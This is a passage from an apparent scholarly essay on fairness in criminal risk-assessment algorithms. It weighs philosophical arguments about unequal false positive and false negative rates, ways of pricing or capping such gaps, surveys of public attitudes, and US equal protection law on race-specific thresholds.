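| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate (heads predicted, tails lands) | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate (tails predicted, heads lands) | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The predictor makes mistakes, but no other predictor would make fewer on average, and it doesn't use information about which room people are in. Both of its error rates are higher in room 2, although the base rates are equal. The philosopher Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness and finds that this predictor violates all of them except calibration. He argues that because the predictor is plainly fair, none of the other ten can be a requirement of fairness.

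He also rejects the weaker claim that a violation is always somewhat unfair, even if other considerations outweigh it. If the predictor is perfectly fair, its unequal error rates are not unfair at all. This is a problem for any official who would apply a fixed penalty to every error-rate gap, because the gap between the rooms should carry no penalty.

Hedden's conclusion is about predictions, and he accepts that officials can use a fair prediction unfairly. If using a fair algorithm harms a disadvantaged group and officials can't reduce the harm another way, he thinks they can have good reason to change or abandon the algorithm. But he would prefer that they first look for a remedy outside it. A city that wants less traffic and less inequality could charge every driver at rush hour and cut taxes for low earners, instead of exempting poor drivers from the charge. Similarly, a county could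 keep its risk scores and reduce the harm of being flagged.

### Would anyone prefer to be in the other group?

In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long asks what people in the group with the higher false positive rate could reasonably complain about. He describes a teacher whose false positive rate is 10% in one section of a class and 40% in the other. If she marks everyone's work to the same standard, no student has a reason to prefer the section with the lower rate, because the same work would get the same grade there. Long concludes that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness, although he allows that the rates can matter indirectly.

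The argument applies to groups A and B. Of the 450 harmless people in group A, 230 have a score of 10% or 30% and are certain to go free, while 220 have a score of 60% or 80% and are certain to go to jail. The group's false positive rate is 48.9%, but nobody in it faces a 48.9% chance of jail. A harmless person with a score of 60% would go to jail in either group.

He might see it differently before he knew his score. If he knew only that he was not going to offend, he would prefer to be in group B, where his chance of jail would be 14.9%. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, study a kind of fairness in which nobody envies anyone else's treatment, and identify conditions under which it is equivalent to equal error rates. Whether the man has a reason for envy therefore depends on whether we compare him with people who have the same score or with people who are equally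 harmless. Long's side can answer that the man's real fear is a high score, and that a different group label would not change his score.

### Why race is not like a room

In a reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue that people are not like coins. The label on a coin gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a defendant's risk score is based on how similar people behaved in the past. They accept that not every automated decision system must have equal error rates, but they think equal error rates are still relevant and may even be required for some of the most widely used systems.

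This difference matters partly because developers decide how much to learn about each group. Suppose the organisers measure every coin carefully in room 1 but only roughly in room 2, where half the coins labelled 60% really have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 30% chance. The labels are still calibrated, but the predictor would predict heads for someone in room 2 whose coin has a 30% chance of heads, and tails for someone in room 1 with an equally biased coin. People with such coins have a good reason to prefer room 1, so this is unfair by Long's own test.

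But a gap in error rates does not prove that developers neglected one group. In Broward County, the model built by Corbett-Davies and Goel ranked Black defendants by risk slightly more accurately than it ranked white defendants, so Black defendants' higher false positive rate does not seem to result from worse information about them.

Race can also affect the facts behind the score. In Hedden's case, people receive their coins before they enter a room, so the room cannot affect the coin. He acknowledges that race does influence people's behaviour and the features that models use. A harmless Black man might have two drug arrests, both from a heavily policed street. Changing the race on his file would not change his score, but if he had grown up white in another neighbourhood, he might have had no arrests and a much lower score. He could reasonably say that he is in jail partly because of his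 race. His complaint is mainly about policing, though, and the gap in error rates does not measure how much policing contributed to it.

### Unequal error ratios as a warning

Hellman, a law professor, agrees that a gap in error rates does not make a tool unfair but thinks it is a reason for suspicion. She argues that predictive accuracy concerns what a court should believe about a defendant, while fairness concerns what the court should do. She judges the court's actions by dividing each group's false positive rate by its false negative rate. In Broward County, this ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

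These ratios seem to show how the tool balances the two errors. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a terrorist, whereas criminal courts acquit many guilty people to avoid convicting an innocent one. Hellman writes that COMPAS appears to "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen". A legal system that required less proof to convict Black defendants than white ones would obviously discriminate.

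She then explains that this appearance is misleading because fairness requires the same balance between errors for people about whom the court has the same evidence, and group error rates do not measure that balance. Groups A and B have error ratios of 3.8 and 0.4 even though they share a single threshold and their scores are exact. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to check the data for bias, to spend more on improving the data, and to ask whether the tool makes an earlier injustice worse. In *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher similarly argues that violations of statistical fairness criteria in general are evidence of unfairness.

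Fair tools will usually have gaps in error rates when base rates differ, so a gap alone should raise suspicion only slightly. A gap can also shrink while unfairness grows, as it did when police made 500 more arrests in group A. Officials therefore also need to check other things, such as whether people just above the threshold offend at the same rate in each group and whether arrests match victims' reports.

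### Past injustice

Hellman's concern about earlier injustice applies even when the data are accurate. She imagines a parole board that knows victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend. If the board refuses parole for that reason, it harms a person because somebody else wronged him as a child. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. If group A has higher scores because its members went to worse schools, detaining more of them may also compound an injustice.

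But this complaint does not depend on prediction errors. A man who is likely to reoffend because he was abused can make it whether or not he would have reoffended. In an abstract for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), the legal scholar Ben Eidelson points out that some concerns about injustice become more serious as predictions become more accurate. A flawless predictor would jail all 550 offenders in group A and all 330 in group B. It would have no error-rate gap, but if past injustice caused the extra offending in group A, it would severely compound that injustice.

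Past injustice is therefore a better reason to weigh all of detention's effects on group A, including the harm to people who would have offended, than to weigh the gap in error rates. Hellman might object to offsetting those harms with benefits to other members of the group. She replies to Huq's net-burden view by imagining an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades, which helps less-prepared men who compete with them for jobs. The men who took the exam still have a complaint. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how to weigh such a complaint against the safety of future crime victims.

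### An equal risk of being wronged

The most direct argument for giving the gap its own weight applies even without biased data or past injustice. The philosopher John Rawls described the criminal trial as an imperfect procedure because it aims to convict only the guilty but cannot always succeed. Every innocent defendant has an equal claim to acquittal, so it can seem unfair to expose one group of innocent people to a greater risk of conviction, even if the procedure convicts as few innocent people as possible overall.

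Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil, whom Hellman cites, argue that equal protection requires everyone to face an equal risk of mistaken conviction. The philosopher David Gray Grant defends a related position on algorithms. He argues that procedural fairness requires his revised version of the equalised odds criterion, and that this version avoids several objections to the usual one.

Any version of this argument has to specify whose risks should be equal. The earlier lottery released 382 of the 400 people in group A with a 60% risk. The groups' average risks would match, but a harmless person with that score would have a 4.5% chance of jail in group A and a 100% chance in group B. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) calls this sort of randomisation intuitively disturbing.

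Requiring that every harmless person face the same risk of jail would also rule out the single threshold, because a harmless person with an 80% score goes to jail and one with a 10% score does not. A court could meet this requirement only by ignoring the scores. Someone who wants equality between races but not between individuals needs to explain why racial averages are special.

The history of racial discrimination could explain why a gap in error rates matters more between racial groups than between arbitrary ones. If courts keep jailing harmless Black people more often than harmless white people, Black people may reasonably conclude that the courts value their liberty less. That would be a harm beyond the individual detentions, and a gap between arbitrary groups would not cause it. But the weight given to the gap would then depend on how much of this harm it does, which would vary between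 groups and places.

### Levelling down

Anyone who gives the gap in error rates a weight of its own must think that closing it is an improvement in one respect, even if nobody benefits. Critics of equality find this hard to accept, and the philosopher Derek Parfit called their complaint the levelling-down objection. In the example, a court could equalise the overall error rates in groups A and B by deliberately making 60 more mistakes in group B, without helping anyone in group A.

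Lily Hu and Yiling Chen show in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2020) that stricter requirements for equality between groups can leave both groups worse off. Always preferring the classifier with the smaller gap therefore violates the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is an improvement if it benefits some people and harms nobody. A defender of equality can reply that levelling down, or narrowing the gap by making people worse off, is better in one way but worse overall. Officials can take that position if they give the gap limited weight, but not if they insist on closing it completely.

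Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but how people compare with one another doesn't matter in itself. Hu and Chen's method suits this view because it translates a classifier's objective into weights on the welfare of individuals and groups, so officials can see whose losses the classifier weights more heavily.

The two views rank policies for groups A and B differently. Suppose one official cares about the gap and would accept five extra errors to narrow it by one percentage point. Another official ignores the gap but counts group A's losses twice because its members are worse off in other ways. In the last column, only group A's false positives count twice, which would make sense if the victims of missed offenders came from the whole city. Lower totals are better.

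| Policy | Gap in false positive rates | Errors in A and B | Errors plus five per point of gap | All errors in A count twice | Only false positives in A count twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold for both | 34.0 points | 290 and 230 | 690 | 810 | 740 |
| A's threshold raised to 70% | 1.6 points | 370 and 230 | 608 | 970 | 660 |
| B's threshold lowered to 20% | 2.6 points | 290 and 350 | 653 | 930 | 860 |

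Lowering the threshold for group B jails 210 more harmless people in that group, prevents 90 crimes, and releases nobody in group A. The official who cares about the gap still prefers this to the original policy. Giving group A extra weight can never justify the change, because the change leaves group A's errors the same and adds a net 120 errors in group B.

Giving priority to group A supports raising its threshold only in some cases. If group A also suffers the crimes of its missed offenders, the original policy is best no matter how much extra weight the group's losses receive, because the 50% threshold already produces the fewest errors in group A. If only the group's wrongful detentions receive extra weight, raising the threshold becomes the best policy once each detention counts for more than 1.5 times its normal weight.

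Group membership is also a crude guide to who is worse off, since some members of group A are prosperous and some of group B are poor. Kasy recommends studying how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare within groups as well as between them. A court that followed this advice would give extra weight to the losses of poor defendants in either group.

### How people judge unequal models

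In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether people regard such gaps as unfair. Participants read about a system that detects cancer in patients of two races, Race A and Race B. In most questions, they saw how accurate a separate model was for each race, such as 88% and 78%, and sometimes how much training data each race had. They then rated the fairness of three final systems from 1 to 7. In that example, one system was 88% accurate for both races, another was 83% accurate for both, and the third kept the original difference.

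When the separate models differed in accuracy by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They rated it significantly higher than the system that used the average accuracy for both races, but its lead over the system that raised both races to the higher accuracy was less certain. When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants did not know their accuracy, participants preferred equal treatment. They were also less confident about keeping a difference when the race with the more accurate model had 3 or 20 times as much training data as the other, apparently because the extra data might have caused the difference.

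These answers fit the infra-marginality argument, and the reaction to unequal data fits the idea that a gap is a warning. But they provide little guidance for bail. Of the 380 people who began the survey, only 85 met the criteria for inclusion, and most of those had some background in machine learning. The scenario did not involve jailing anyone, and the questions concerned overall accuracy, not false positive or false negative rates.

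Participants also tended to rate a system with figures of 88% for one race and 78% for the other as fairer than one with 88% for both, although the equal system would help one race and harm nobody. Neither a concern for equality nor priority for the worse-off can explain this. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original figures as a reference point. If so, the ratings may partly reflect what participants expected a model to do rather than what they thought patients were owed.

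### What weight the gap should have

If Corbett-Davies and Goel, Hedden and Long are right, the gap doesn't matter in itself, and the court should keep the 50% threshold for groups A and B rather than accept additional errors to narrow it. An official could still raise group A's threshold because detention does more harm in that group or because its members are worse off, but reducing the gap would not be the reason.

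If officials treat the gap as a warning, as Hellman and Fleisher do, they have to spend money on an investigation before accepting any extra errors. They would also have to decide in advance how large a gap should trigger an investigation. If they found that arrests exaggerated offending in group A, they would correct the scores. If they found accurate data and no earlier injustice, the gap would give them no further reason to change the policy.

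People who believe everyone should face an equal risk of being wronged would give the gap a positive weight even if an investigation found nothing wrong. They might accept the 80 extra errors from raising group A's threshold. They would also need to decide which groups the principle covers, and whether jailing more harmless people in group B counts as progress. If fairness strictly requires equal rates, as Grant's position suggests, a limit on the gap would express that better than a weight.

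The case for giving the gap in error rates a positive weight is weak for groups A and B as described, because nobody would be treated differently if only their group label changed. The case is stronger for Black and white Americans, but it rests mostly on biased records, unequal information and the wider harms of detention, which officials should try to correct or count directly. A separate weight on the gap is easiest to defend where officials cannot measure these harms well, or where people conclude from the gap itself that the courts value their liberty less.

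## Putting a price or a limit on the gap

An official who thinks the gap matters in itself has to decide how much more overall error to accept in exchange for a smaller gap, and state that decision in a form an analyst can apply. (Someone who thinks it doesn't would accept no extra error to reduce it.) The table shows three common forms, applied to groups A and B with both errors counted equally.

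| Form | What the analyst does | Result for groups A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Minimises errors plus a charge for each percentage point of gap, here three errors | No gap, 596 errors |
| Cap | Minimises errors while keeping the gap within a limit, here 10 points | Gap of 10 points, 574 errors |
| Budget | Minimises the gap while keeping errors within a limit, here 5% above the lowest possible total | Gap of 22 points, 546 errors |

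All three results lie on the same trade-off curve. The forms differ in what the official has to state and in what can change later without anyone having agreed to it. As the population changes, the number of extra errors can grow under a cap, while the gap can grow under a price or a budget.

### Which policy wins at each price

In the example, releasing people in group A who have a 60% risk narrows the false positive gap with the fewest added errors, 2.25 for each percentage point. A court should keep the 50% threshold if it would accept fewer than 2.25 extra errors to narrow the gap by a point, and close the gap completely if it would accept more. The answer changes if a missed offender counts as two false positives.

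| Judgment about costs | Price per point, in false positives | Best policy | Gap | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | Below 2.25 | 50% threshold for both groups | 34.0 points | 520 |
| Equally bad | Above 2.25 | Release 382 people in A with a 60% risk | None | 596 |
| Missed offender twice as bad | Below 0.96 | 50% threshold for both groups | 34.0 points | 720 |
| Missed offender twice as bad | 0.96 to 5.2 | Flag the 300 people in B with a 30% risk as well | 2.6 points | 750 |
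| Missed offender twice as bad | Above 5.2 | Flag about 20 people in B with a 10% risk too | None | 764 |

With the higher weight on missed offenders, a price of just one false positive per point of gap leads the court to jail more people in group B, most of them harmless. An official who meant the price to help group A might be dismayed, but the price is working as designed, because it applies to the difference between the groups regardless of which group's error rate changes.

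A penalty on one gap also leaves other gaps uncounted. Suppose both errors are equally bad and the official sets a penalty of two errors per point of gap. If the penalty applies only to the gap in false positive rates, the court keeps the 50% threshold. If it also applies to the gap in false negative rates, the best policy is to release 244 people in group A, just enough to equalise the false negative rates.

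The number of errors allowed per point of gap was set for 2,000 people. In a county that assesses 20,000, each point of gap involves ten times as many people, so the number of errors allowed should also be ten times as high. A rate doesn't need this adjustment. Allowing 2.25 errors among 2,000 people for each point of gap is the same as allowing about 0.11 percentage points of overall error.

### The price implied by a cap

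Capping the gap implies a judgment about how many extra errors a narrower gap is worth, even if the official never states one. The court narrows the gap only until it reaches the cap, so the official must have been willing to accept at least as many extra errors as the last point of narrowing added.

That number depends on whom the court has to release. Group A has 450 harmless people, so lowering its false positive rate by one percentage point means 4.5 fewer false positives.

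| Risk of the people released to meet the cap | Extra errors per point of gap closed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 2.25 |
| 80% | 13.5 |

A state that imposed the same 10-point cap on every county could be accepting 75 times as much harm for each point closed in one county as in another of the same size. In Broward County, the gap in false positive rates was 18 points, and closing it would have meant an estimated 7% more violent crime by released defendants. A cap of zero there implies accepting at least 0.4% more violent crime to close the last point, and probably more, since closing the last points normally adds the most crime.

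A fixed price also makes a 10-point cap for groups A and B hard to explain. Each point removed from the gap adds the same 2.25 errors, so an official who accepts those errors to remove the first 24 points seems to have the same reason to remove the other 10. One consistent explanation is that large gaps are disproportionately bad. If the official treats a gap as equivalent to 0.1125 errors times the square of its size in points, the sum of this penalty and the actual errors is lowest at a gap of exactly 10 points. Someone who cannot accept this or a similar reason has probably picked 10 because it is a round number.

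In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) argue for stating directly how much weight the gap should get. They score a policy by the value of its results minus a constant times the disparity between groups, and treat the constant as a summary of someone's preferences, not as a rule of fairness. Their example is a programme that offers free rides to people with court dates. In a simulation, the programme could afford rides for a third of these people, and one of two equally large groups benefited less from a ride. The policy with equal false negative rates was on the trade-off curve, so it was the best policy for some value of the constant. For an official who preferred a different value, requiring equal rates could give a worse result.

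There are still two reasons to prefer a cap. An auditor can check a cap from a table of outcomes, but needs the whole curve to check that a court applied a price. And someone who believes justice requires equal rates will not accept a larger gap in exchange for less overall error. Most officials who choose a cap seem to have neither reason in mind, and they should at least calculate how much overall error the last point of reduction in the gap adds.

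### Gaps justified by differences in risk

A single cap also treats every pair of groups alike, even though some differ far more in risk than others. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, propose a limit that depends on this difference. In their first example, everyone in one group has a risk of 51% and everyone in the other has a risk of 49%. With a threshold of 50%, the court flags everyone in the riskier group and nobody in the other, so the false positive rates are 100% and 0%. An earlier test by Jung, Corbett-Davies and others would accept this gap because the groups' risks differ. Menghani and his co-authors think that a two-point difference in risk cannot justify a 100-point gap in false positive rates, though they would accept the same gap if the risks were 99% and 1%.

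Their criterion for false positives is

FPR_A − FPR_B ≤ λ × (r_A − r_B)

Here r is the average true risk of the people in each group who did not offend, and A is the group with the higher average. If the group with the higher false positive rate has the lower average risk, the criterion allows no gap at all. Lambda (λ) depends on three costs:

λ = (1 + C_FN/C_FP) / (C_gap/C_FP)

C_FN and C_FP are the costs of a false negative and a false positive, as before. C_gap is the additional cost of each false positive a group has beyond the number it would have at the overall false positive rate.

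If lambda is zero, the criterion requires equal false positive rates. As lambda grows without limit, any difference in risk justifies any gap, as in the earlier test. The 51% and 49% groups would need a lambda of at least 50 to pass, while groups at 99% and 1% would need about 1.02.

The value of flagging someone rises by C_FP + C_FN for each unit increase in their risk. Menghani and colleagues derive the formula by adding up this extra value for the harmless people in the riskier group and requiring the total to be at least as large as the cost of that group's excess false positives.

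### Asking an official for the cost of the gap

To find C_gap, they suggest asking a policymaker to compare two systems. The first system has a false positive rate of 40% in one group and 20% in another of the same size. The second has the same rate in both groups. The policymaker then says how high that shared rate would have to be before the first system became preferable.

Suppose the policymaker answers 36%. The unequal system averages 30%, so the policymaker would accept 6 more points of false positives to remove a gap of 20 points. The relative cost of the gap, C_gap/C_FP, is then 4 × 6/20 = 1.2. If both kinds of error are equally bad, lambda is 2/1.2, or 1.67.

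In the running example, harmless people have an average risk of 43% in group A and 24% in group B, a difference of 0.19. The criterion therefore allows a gap of 1.67 × 0.19, or 0.32. The actual gap is 0.34, slightly over the limit. Releasing about 26 of the people in group A with a 60% risk would bring the gap within the limit but add 5 errors.

But the same answer supports a much bigger change. At the overall false positive rate, group A would have 91 fewer false positives, and at 1.2 each their excess cost is 110. Closing the gap completely adds only 76 errors. An official who gave this answer and wanted the lowest total cost should therefore close the gap completely, while the criterion would leave most of it in place. The results differ because the criterion compares the cost of the gap with the average value of flagging riskier people, 102 here, and does not account for the number of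 errors that closing the gap would add.

Putting a penalty on the gap also handles the case that motivated the criterion. With 1,000 people in each group, closing the gap between the 51% and 49% groups adds 20 errors, or 0.2 per point. For the groups at 99% and 1%, it adds 980, or 9.8 per point. A modest penalty would close the first gap and leave the second. The criterion is better suited to auditing, which is how Menghani and colleagues present it. They describe a violation as one piece of evidence that cannot settle whether a tool does more harm than good.

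Their audit method searches every combination of recorded traits for the group that violates the criterion most clearly. It then raises that group's threshold and searches again. The table gives the results for false positives in the COMPAS data. It also gives the answer each lambda implies to the question about 40% and 20%, if both errors are equally bad.

| Lambda | Shared rate judged as bad as 40% and 20% | Groups found in the first three searches (roughly) |
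|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63% | People with more than five prior offences; people under 25; older Black and Native American defendants |
| 1 | 40% | Black, Hispanic and Native American defendants with more than five prior offences and a felony charge; women under 25 with a felony charge; Black defendants |
| 3 | 33% | None |
| 10 | 31% | None |

Someone who would accept a rise in error from 30% to 33% to remove the gap would not object to any of the gaps in COMPAS, while someone who would accept a rise to 40% would object to several. The audit flagged young women only at a lambda of 1. Their false positive rate was less unusual than that of some other groups, but so was their risk. The method detects only statistically clear violations, so it can miss those affecting small groups. It also estimates true risk from recorded rearrests, which are an imperfect measure of it.

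A policymaker whose answer is in the 40% row is indifferent between the unequal system and one that raises the better-off group's rate to match the worse-off group's. Anyone who answers above 40% would rather see both groups do worse than keep the gap. Many people who give such an answer may not realise that they have endorsed levelling down. A good interviewer would point this out and let them reconsider, just as Menghani and colleagues propose warning anyone who answers below 30%.

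Their question also leaves out how many offenders each system misses. A respondent could reasonably assume that a system with more false positives catches more offenders, and accept a higher shared false positive rate for that reason rather than for the sake of equality.

### Learning the price from choices

Most people find it easier to choose between two options than to name a number. Suppose an analyst believes that the most extra errors an official would accept to narrow the gap by one point is somewhere between zero and eight. The analyst could ask whether the official would accept 40 more errors to narrow the gap by 10 points. If the official says yes, the maximum is at least four errors per point, and the next question would be whether they would accept 60 errors for the same reduction. Each answer halves the range, so five answers narrow it to a quarter of an error per point.

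Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extend this idea to someone whose other judgments are also unknown. They assume the person scores classifiers by a weighted sum of error rates and gaps, and they recover the weights in three stages:

1. Both groups have the same error rates in every option, so there is no gap, and the choices reveal only how the person weighs false positives against false negatives.
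2. One group gets a classifier that treats everyone alike, for example by flagging them all, while the other group's error rates vary. The analyst then knows in advance which group has the higher rate of each kind, and can work out how much each gap matters compared with the other.
3. One group gets a classifier that decides at random, and the other gets one with error rates at least as high. A search like the one above finds how much the gaps matter compared with the errors.

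The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of weights. Each pair of groups has its own set of weights, so five groups need ten sets. The method tolerates wrong answers when two options are almost equally good.

Hiranandani and colleagues recovered the weights closely, but only in tests with simulated respondents. At the precision they used, a person would have to answer hundreds of questions even with two groups and two outcomes. Many of the options to compare would also be bizarre, such as flagging every member of one group or using a classifier that does worse than chance. A computer program can apply its weights consistently to such options, but an official who has to imagine jailing everyone in group B may refuse to choose either option.

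Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, allow for people who care about the square of a gap, like the official with the 10-point cap. They also tested a simpler version of the method on ten people, using a cancer diagnosis task with no groups and therefore no gap. They inferred each person's weights from a series of choices, then used those weights to predict 15 further choices. The predictions were right 73% of the time for one person and between 87% and 100% of the time for the other nine.

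The weights varied widely. One person treated a missed cancer as about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, while two others treated it as about 31 times as bad. If ten people can disagree this much about a familiar medical choice, there is little reason to expect close agreement on how much weight to give a gap in error rates between racial groups. The pilot does suggest that an individual's choices can be consistent enough to measure, although the researchers had no other method to compare theirs with.

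### What surveys have found

Researchers have surveyed the public several times about trade-offs of this kind. The clearest survey concerns free rides to court, a choice that doesn't directly send anyone to jail. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues polled 144 Americans chosen to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Respondents read about a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where rides for Black residents cost more because they lived farther from the courthouse. Respondents then chose how to divide a fixed budget for rides.

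Only 19% of respondents chose the option that got the most people to court. The most common choice was to give Black residents half the rides, which matched their share of the population, and many respondents gave them more. On average, respondents gave Black residents 55% of the rides.

This is good evidence that most people will give up some efficiency for a more equal distribution, but the sacrifice was small. In the simulation behind the question, the most efficient policy got 730 more people to court and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. With equal shares, the gain fell to 710 people, a drop of under 3%. Closing the gap between groups A and B raises errors by 15%, and the poll doesn't show how many people would accept that.

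The earlier paper on free rides reports a similar poll of 136 people. Democrats more often chose to give Black clients over half the rides, but the average share chosen was about half in both parties, and opinions varied widely within each. The researchers showed the options in ascending order to some respondents and descending order to others, to reduce the influence of the first option.

In *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness*, Pierson (2017) asked respondents about a criminal risk scoring program that was much more likely to rate a Black defendant as high risk than a white one, even when neither would reoffend. She explained that removing such disparities would make the program less accurate, which could increase crime or put more low-risk people in jail. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant more support for removing the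 disparities.

| Respondents | Men's average | Women's average |
|---|---|---|
| 163 people recruited through social media and email | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 87 computer science students, before a class on the subject | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| The same students, after the class | 4.4 | 5.0 |

Women were more willing than men to give up accuracy, although the difference after the class could have been due to chance. The students had read ProPublica's article before the class, which was an hour-long lecture with discussion. Their support for using algorithms instead of judges rose noticeably, but their views on this trade-off barely changed. Pierson suggests that opinions about facts may be easier to change than opinions about what fairness means.

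These averages don't show how many extra errors people would accept to reduce the disparity. The ends of the scale were maximum accuracy and no disparity, and the question did not specify how much accuracy would be lost, so someone who answered 4 might accept a few more errors or many more.

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), each participant saw up to 20 pairs of hypothetical algorithms, with their predictions for ten people and what those people actually did. Software chose each new pair based on the participant's earlier answers. This design can show which kind of gap a person cares about, but not how much accuracy they would give up to reduce it, because the two algorithms in a pair were always equally accurate.

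A more recent study suggests that people object to one of the main ways of closing a gap. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on bail with 595 Americans. Each participant read one of four descriptions of an algorithm. In the first, the algorithm was equally likely to recommend release for similar defendants from any group. In the second, it favoured historically marginalised groups, and in the third, it favoured privileged ones. The fourth description did not mention groups.

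Participants gave the best ratings to the algorithm that treated similar defendants alike. On average, they rated the one that favoured marginalised groups about as badly as the one that favoured privileged groups. Participants who were not white rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups about as highly as equal treatment, while white participants rated it lower. The researchers found no clear effect of political views in the bail experiment, but they did find one in a parallel experiment on hiring.

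Lima and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies that, unlike the work above, were about error rates. Harrison and others found that people preferred bail algorithms with equal false positive rates across groups. Cheng and others studied predictions about child maltreatment and found that people preferred equalising both false positive and true positive rates.

The results are consistent if people like equal error rates as an outcome but dislike treating similar defendants differently to get them. In groups A and B, the court can equalize error rates only by treating similar defendants differently. People will probably support the policy if a survey mentions only equal rates and oppose it if the survey mentions only different thresholds for different races, so neither survey would measure what they think of the whole policy. A better question would state that a harmless person with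 a 60% risk would almost certainly go free in group A and go to jail in group B, and then give the number of extra errors.

### How wording can change the answer

Even when a question is complete, its wording can affect the answer. Closing the gap between groups A and B can be described as adding 76 errors, or as keeping 153 harmless people out of jail and leaving 229 more offenders free. Both descriptions are correct, but a respondent who sees only the first may not realise how many people the change affects.

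The measure of inequality can determine which threshold seems more equal. Under the 50% threshold, harmless people in group A are 3.3 times as likely to go to jail as those in group B. Raising the threshold to 80% for everyone reduces the gap from 34 percentage points to 10 but raises the ratio to 4.5. A respondent who sees the gap in points would think the groups had become more equal, while one who sees the ratio would think the opposite. An interviewer should give the actual rates, preferably as numbers of people out of 100.

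Lima and colleagues told some participants that courts had long treated certain groups unjustly, but this did not detectably change how those participants rated any of the algorithms.

### Whose answers should count

Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, suggests asking groups of ethicists or other relevant decision-makers. They can handle difficult questions, but few of them will ever be wrongly detained or live near someone a court wrongly released. Judges and police chiefs know the system better, but their answers may reflect fear of blame. Pierson worries that the people who design algorithms are unrepresentative, and that the people harmed by the algorithms often can't vote the designers out.

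Menghani and colleagues propose consulting many groups, especially those who are affected but would otherwise have no say. For a county's bail policy, that suggests consulting the county's residents, including people who have been in jail and crime victims. A national panel is cheaper, but its members would be choosing a tradeoff between unequal error rates and overall error that mostly affects other people.

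Their answers will conflict, and the method of combining them can decide the policy. Suppose the five members of a county commission would accept 0, 0, 1, 4 and 20 extra errors per point. The average is 5, which is above 2.25, so the court would close the gap between groups A and B, but the median is 1, which would lead the court to keep the 50% threshold. The average lets the member who said 20 outweigh the three who would reject the change. The median gives the same result as a majority vote on the two policies, and no member can move it by exaggerating.

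A majority can also overrule the people who bear most of the errors. If group A is the smaller group, and most of its residents would accept more than 2.25 errors per point while most other residents would accept none, the median will not show the split. The county should publish each group's answers separately and leave the decision to elected officials who have to defend it. Alternatively, it could report results for a range of values and let readers apply their own, as Menghani and colleagues suggest for audits. They admit that this may not be enough when someone has to adopt a policy.

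Commissioners who disagree about the price often still want the same policy. If both errors are equally bad, they only need to settle whether the price is above or below 2.25, so one who says 4 and one who says 20 agree on the policy. It therefore makes sense to calculate the price at which the policy changes before asking anyone for theirs.

### Counting the same harm twice

The price on the gap should cover only harm that the error costs don't already include. Suppose officials decide that jailing a harmless person in group A does 20% more harm than in group B, because so many of group A's families already have someone in jail, so they count each false positive in group A as 1.2 errors. Detaining group A members who have a 60% risk is still worthwhile, since the expected cost is 0.48 per person detained and 0.60 per person released.

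The officials then consult residents, who say they would accept two more errors for each point by which the gap narrows. If false positives and false negatives counted equally, this would not change the policy, because narrowing the gap by a point would add 2.25 errors. But with the extra weight on false positives, releasing people in group A adds only 1.35 weighted errors per point. The court therefore releases 382 people, although neither the extra weight nor the residents' willingness to accept more errors would have justified this alone.

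That is the right result if the residents were thinking of something else, such as a loss of trust in the courts. If they were thinking of the harm to the same families, the court has counted it twice. The numbers look the same in either case, so the interviewer has to ask for reasons as well as a price. She could tell respondents that the policy already gives extra weight to the harm to families, then ask how much they would still give up to narrow the gap. If they mention biased arrest records, she should pass that on to whoever corrects the scores and leave it out of the price. Once they set these reasons aside, some people will find they would give up nothing more.

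## Checking what the law allows

The law may forbid the policy that follows from an official's decision about how heavily to weigh the gap in error rates or how large a gap to allow. Closing the gap between groups A and B means treating equally risky people differently by group. If the groups are races, that is the kind of rule American courts are most likely to strike down.

### Different thresholds for different races

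The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment requires states to protect everyone equally under the law. When a government treats people differently by race, judges apply strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive policy would serve it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect race-specific thresholds to trigger this test, because a court using them could release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. A government that wants to help a disadvantaged group must still pass the test.

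Governments rarely pass strict scrutiny. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It said that its precedents outside university admissions had accepted only two compelling interests: avoiding imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law. The Court's list in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a ruling on electoral districts, repeats these two interests and adds compliance with the Voting Rights Act, which the ruling reads narrowly, but it does not include equal error rates.

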